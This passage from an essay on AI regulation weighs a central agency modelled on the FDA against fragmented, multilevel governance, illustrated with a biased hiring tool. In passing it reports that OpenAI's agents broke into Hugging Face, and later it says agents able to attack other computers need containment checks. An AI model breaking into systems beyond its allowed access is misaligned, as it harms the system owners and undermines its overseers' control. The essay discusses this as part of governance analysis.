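*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposes an American agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The new agency would classify algorithms, set performance standards and require approval before companies could sell the most dangerous ones. A company might have to show that its self-driving software was as safe per mile as a typical car in 2012. The agency could also attach conditions to its approval, such as limiting a cruise-control system to highways.

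Tutt compares this agency with two alternatives. If the states regulated algorithms, companies would face up to fifty standards for products that cross state lines. If existing federal agencies did it, each would see only one use of the technology. The same algorithm might steer a car and a drone under different rules, and the aviation regulator might never learn what the car regulator had learned. Tutt also thinks one agency could recruit scarce experts more easily than ten agencies could.

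Some of the best evidence for a single regulator comes from Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren's case for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Before the Bureau existed, banking regulators had the authority to protect borrowers but lacked the motivation, while the Federal Trade Commission was motivated but lacked the authority, so neither acted. More meetings between those agencies probably wouldn't have solved the problem.

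Controlling entry to the market also gives a regulator influence that fines don't. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that rich technology companies treat fines as a budget item, whereas a drug company can't sell its product until the regulator approves it. The report cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who notes that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A regulator that controls market entry can therefore make companies produce the knowledge it lacks, which directly challenges the premise that no single actor has enough knowledge.

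Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, prefers an agency that certifies AI systems but can't ban them. People harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence, while those harmed by an uncertified one would not, and could recover the full amount from any of the companies behind it. Developers could test systems before certification without this strict liability, but only in a closed environment. The agency might also forbid tests on networked computers, a restriction Scherer suggested ten years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

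Suppose a product causes €10 million of harm a year, certification costs €2 million a year, and victims could prove negligence for 30 per cent of the harm. The company would pay €10 million without a certificate and €5 million with one, so it would apply for one. But if only a tenth of the victims realised what had happened and sued, it would pay €1 million without a certificate and €2.3 million with one. The scheme therefore suits self-driving cars, whose victims know they have been hit, much better than hiring software, whose victims may not know they have been harmed.

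A single authority has its own risks. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* warns that advance approval would delay useful products and favour large companies, which have the money for lawyers and a long wait. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* adds that certification could become a box-ticking exercise and distract from laws that agencies can already enforce. The industry has sometimes asked for such a regulator. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI telling the Senate in May 2023 that the country needed "a new agency" to license the most capable AI. Altman may have been sincere, but licensing would also have kept out some of OpenAI's competitors.

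Tutt accepts that concentrated authority risks capture, but thinks dividing it is more likely to produce "incoherence and inaction". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Tutt recommended as a model, has since shown that a single regulator is also vulnerable to presidential control. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the bureau's director at will, and in February 2025 an acting director told the staff to stop nearly all their work. A president can also weaken several federal agencies at once, but has much less control over state regulators and private lawsuits.

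### Lessons from drugs and aircraft

Tutt and Scherer each propose a regulator that works alongside other institutions. Tutt would let other agencies keep primary jurisdiction over particular technologies, and notes that two agencies are harder to capture than one. Scherer would have the legislature set the goals and approve the definition of AI, the agency certify systems, and the courts decide who pays for harm.

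The FDA doesn't work alone either. Companies run trials of new drugs, and ethics committees review the trials. Doctors decide which patients get a drug, may prescribe it for uses the agency never approved, and report side effects.

Aviation, the most likely counterexample to the third premise, follows a similar pattern. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses pilots and certifies aircraft. But since 1976 American pilots have sent confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, because they would be less willing to admit them to the agency that can take away their licences. A separate board investigates crashes. The FAA also let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. After the aircraft's second fatal crash, on 10 March 2019, China grounded it on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March.

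So even a powerful regulator needed others to supply information, and in this case others acted first. This supports the third premise, but it does not justify a weak regulator, since NASA's reports improve safety partly because the FAA can order airlines to change what they do.

### Centralising across borders

A national authority can't control a model that developers build and sell abroad. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2018), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, therefore proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization. They expected governments to disagree about the technology and to guard their military secrets, so the organisation would start informally and issue non-binding guidelines. It might acquire binding powers later, as GATT, the postwar trade agreement, grew into the World Trade Organization.

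Some supporters of a central international body wanted governments to create it before national policies diverged, because countries find it politically hard to reverse laws they have already passed. The EU and several American states have since passed their own. *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (Bayer, 2026) proposes a narrower version, in which the EU would lead a body concerned with the gravest risks. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, describes seven models for such bodies, from panels that build scientific consensus to organisations that enforce restrictions. A government could easily support a central body that builds consensus but oppose one that enforces restrictions.

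*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines what happened when countries centralised the governance of other subjects. One advantage is authority, as with the WTO, which is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Without a body in charge, treaties can undermine one another. For nearly three decades, for example, the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Centralisation also saves money, which matters most to poor countries and charities that can't afford to send people to dozens of meetings.

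The disadvantages of a central body are slowness and brittleness. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. In the talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38 per cent. Once a central body exists, lobbyists have a single target, and a body that achieves nothing can still block a better one. But having many bodies can also help the powerful, who have the resources to attend every meeting and to move a dispute wherever they expect to win.

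Strict rules also discourage countries from joining. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could take part, and the United States has since left it twice. Cihon and colleagues concluded that much depends on a central body's design and a bad design could be worse than fragmentation. For the time being, they recommended monitoring whether existing bodies contradict one another, cooperate and fill gaps.

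The case against centralising regulation is considerably weaker within one country than internationally. A national legislature can create an agency by majority vote and bind companies that object, so slow negotiations and reluctant members are smaller problems. Capture and brittleness are still risks.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) go further in *Network architecture for global AI policy* and defend dispersal as an advantage. They compare governance to the internet, where traffic can be rerouted if one connection fails. The comparison works only if the governing bodies fail independently. If three inspectors each miss 40 per cent of faults for unrelated reasons, only about 6 per cent of faults will get past all three. If they all rely on the same test results from the vendor, they may all miss the same 40 per cent.

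### Separate pyramids

Lee and colleagues describe AI regulation as fractured in its definitions, its interventions and its outcomes. People disagree about what AI is, so a rule about algorithms may not cover the workers who prepare the data. Interventions range from company codes to binding laws. One survey they cite found 84 sets of ethics guidelines, divided almost equally between public and private organisations, with few from Africa, Central Asia, or Central and South America. The outcomes are unequal because a large company can afford several lawsuits, which is more than a person it has harmed can usually afford even once.

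They also point out that each regulator moves up and down its own enforcement pyramid. Suppose the hiring vendor receives a warning from a data protection authority, another from an equality agency and a request for improvements from its certifier. Each body thinks it is dealing with a first offence, so the vendor stays at the bottom of every pyramid. A regulator that knew about all three might already have fined it. Meanwhile, engineers have to turn vague principles into code, and courts have to settle technology disputes they were never designed to handle.

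European data protection law restricts important decisions that software makes alone, because legislators relied on human reviewers to protect people. In 2021 an Amsterdam court rejected a complaint from Uber drivers who said an algorithm had dismissed them. The court accepted Uber's account that its staff had made the final decisions. The drivers appealed with a trade union's support, and in 2023 a higher court found that human involvement in several of the dismissals had been little more than symbolic.

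### Should the fractures stay?

Lee and colleagues argue that "plastering over" the fractures with unified regulation would be misguided. They borrow the idea of repair from Steven Jackson, who studies how people keep technical systems working. On this view, breakdowns show how a system works and whom it fails, so regulators should study them and keep making repairs. Different groups also suffer different harms, and a uniform rule would leave some of those harms unaddressed.

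This is partly right. The Uber case revealed that a company could use a token human check to avoid the law, which might have gone unnoticed if the law had seemed to work. But correcting a mistake requires someone with the authority to do it, and the drivers benefited only because a court had that power.

The argument about different harms is weaker because it counts only against uniform rules, and a single agency can write different rules for different cases, as the FDA does for vaccines and hip implants. Lee and colleagues also provide evidence against their own conclusion when they observe that large technology companies benefit from fragmentation, which lets the companies present their own codes as the practical choice.

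Lee and colleagues say that only some fractures are worth keeping, but they don't explain how to recognise them. A reasonable test is whether the fracture leaves anyone unprotected. Two agencies can define AI differently without much harm if a rejected job applicant can complain to at least one of them. If both definitions exclude the hiring tool that rejected the applicant, one of the definitions should change. Lee and colleagues' argument is a good reason to preserve different sources of knowledge and different rules for different settings, but not to leave duties unassigned.

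### Three ways to divide the work

Several scholars have tried to assign those duties by level. In *A multilevel framework for AI governance*, Choung, David and Seberger divide the work between governments, corporations and citizens, who depend on one another's trust. Corporations carry most of the burden, while government policy and public demand push them to act. For example, a company might have an internal board that gives risky projects a full review and simple ones a quick check, as universities do with research. Choung, David and Seberger call relying only on citizens "unrealistic and even unfair", since most people know little about AI's risks.

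This is sensible, but the word "corporations" covers both the vendor that built the hiring tool and the employer that uses it. If each thinks the other is checking for bias, the framework doesn't establish which of them was responsible. It also doesn't cover what happens when the public demands nothing, which is likely when applicants don't know that software rejected them.

Shneiderman's *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (2020) gives more specific jobs to teams, organisations and industries. Engineering teams test for bias and keep records that let others reconstruct a failure. Organisations set up review boards and report failures and near misses. At the industry level, independent bodies certify the results. The *Introduction* (2022) to a later account of the model makes government a separate fourth level.

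This list is the most practical of the three because an engineer could start using it immediately. But it describes one organisation at a time, and a hiring decision may involve teams from four companies. It doesn't specify whose records must explain the rejection, or who should receive a near-miss report about someone else's component. The version in Communications of the ACM presents the 15 recommendations as a starting point for discussion, so they still need testing.

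Urs Gasser and Virgilio Almeida's *A Layered Model for AI Governance* (2017) divides the subject into a technical layer covering data and standards, an ethical layer covering principles, and, at the top, a social and legal layer covering norms and legislation. They expected work on standards and principles to come first and specific laws to follow as the technology matured. The model helps show that a bias test answers a technical question but leaves an ethical one open. However, its layers separate kinds of question rather than kinds of actor, so each duty must still be assigned to someone.

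### One hiring tool, seven stages

The table follows the hiring tool from design to retirement and shows who could act on a typical fault at each stage.

| Stage | What goes wrong | Who can see it first | Who can fix it | Who can compel the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | "Good applicant" means someone like past promotions | Designers, or a trade union if anyone consults it | Vendor's managers | Regulator, or a large customer |
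| Data collection | Labellers treat career breaks as a weakness | Labellers | Vendor, which writes their instructions | Regulator with power over data quality |
| Training | The model lowers scores for gaps in employment | Engineers | Vendor's engineers, if managers allow time | Vendor's managers, or a regulator |
| Evaluation | Nobody compares women with and without breaks | Evaluators or an auditor | Vendor | Regulator that sets the terms of the test |
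| Release | The employer uses a stricter cut-off than the vendor tested | Employer's personnel staff | Employer | Regulator or equality agency |
| Use and monitoring | Hurried recruiters read only the top ten names | Recruiters, or applicants who compare results | Employer | Regulator or court |
| Retirement | The employer deletes records that rejected applicants need as evidence | Employer's technical staff | Employer or vendor | Data protection authority or court |

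The strongest part of the multi-scalar case is that different people can notice the fault first at nearly every stage, and few of them would think of telling a distant regulator. But only the vendor or the employer can fix the fault, which supports the rival view that the law should concentrate on firms. A single public authority could also do nearly all the enforcement if a legislature gave it the powers, though it would have difficulty finding out what to require.

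The law is sometimes unclear about whether anyone can compel the vendor. Derek Mobley sued the software vendor Workday rather than the employers who used its software. He says the software repeatedly screened him out of jobs. In 2024 a US federal judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated part of their hiring to it.

### A fault caught and a fault missed

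Suppose 100 small employers use the hiring tool, and each receives applications from ten men and ten women. One employer selects three men and two women. Its impact ratio, the women's selection rate divided by the men's, is 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or 0.67. A ratio that low can be a sign of bias, but selecting one more woman would have raised it to 1, so the employer can't tell whether the tool is biased.

The vendor can add up the results from all 100 employers, who together selected 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women. The impact ratio is 0.21 ÷ 0.30, or 0.70, which is below the common warning level of 0.80. Reaching that level would have required selecting 240 women. If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in 100,000.

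The ratio doesn't explain the gap. But an applicants' group has received complaints from women who took career breaks, and it passes the complaints to the vendor. An engineer compares the scores and finds the cause. The person who signs off the next update must respond in writing, and a regulator can order a repair if the response is inadequate. No single employer, applicant or engineer could have done all this, and a regulator that looked only at the original test would have had no reason to investigate.

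*Global AI Governance* (Zhong, Do and colleagues, 2025) includes a real example of users and employees correcting a fault without a regulator. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's software for cropping photographs seemed to favour white faces. The company's researchers tested the software and found some bias, and in 2021 Twitter largely stopped cropping photographs automatically. But nothing obliged the company to keep doing such work, and in November 2022, under its new owner, Elon Musk, it dismissed most of the team that did it.

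The hiring tool's cut-off shows how everyone can miss a fault. The vendor tests the tool with a cut-off that selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.90, and an auditor confirms the calculation. A large employer then receives more applications than it can handle and raises the cut-off. The tool now selects 100 of 1,000 men and 60 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.60, although the software hasn't changed.

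The employer relies on the auditor's certificate, the auditor relied on the vendor's description of how customers would use the tool, and the vendor assumes that employers check their own results. The regulator relies on all three. One careful person at any of these four organisations could have found the fault using a calculator.

A single authority that approved the tool before sale might have missed this too. Under Tutt's proposal, it could have approved the tool only for a certain range of cut-offs, like cruise control approved only for highways. It would still have needed a way to learn that an employer had gone outside the range.

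### What coordination needs

A law could require whoever changes the cut-off to repeat the bias test. That would make the employer responsible for testing and leave the vendor to supply the means. Legislators can't foresee every such duty, so they also need a default. They could adapt Scherer's liability rule for uncertified systems, so that a victim can claim from any company in the chain if nobody has accepted the duty. Companies would then have a reason to assign duties in their contracts. But small employers have little bargaining power, so the law should assign the most important duties.

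The levels also have to share information. The 100 employers could have sent the vendor the numbers of men and women who applied and were selected, without names. When the vendor found the fault, it would have to warn all 100, including those whose own figures looked fine. Regulators should also share their records of warnings and breaches, so that they can recognise repeat offenders. For people who fear that a report will count against them, reporting to a separate body such as NASA may work better than reporting to the regulator.

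Finally, somebody has to act when a lower level fails. If the vendor hasn't answered the applicants' evidence within, say, 30 days, a public authority should be able to obtain the data itself and order a repair. A 30-day wait is far too long for an AI agent that could attack other computers, so such an agent needs a containment check before its first test. Expecting the authority to step in can make everyone else careless, much as the certificate did, so the authority should still penalise whoever neglected the duty, even after it has dealt with the fault.

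All this takes time and staff. If ten bodies must all keep in touch with each other, they need 45 relationships. If one of them acts as lead authority and passes information between the rest, they need nine. That is a good argument for giving one regulator the central role, but the whole arrangement then suffers if that regulator is captured or loses its budget. The other bodies should therefore keep enough contact to warn one another directly, and applicants should be able to go to court without the lead authority's permission.
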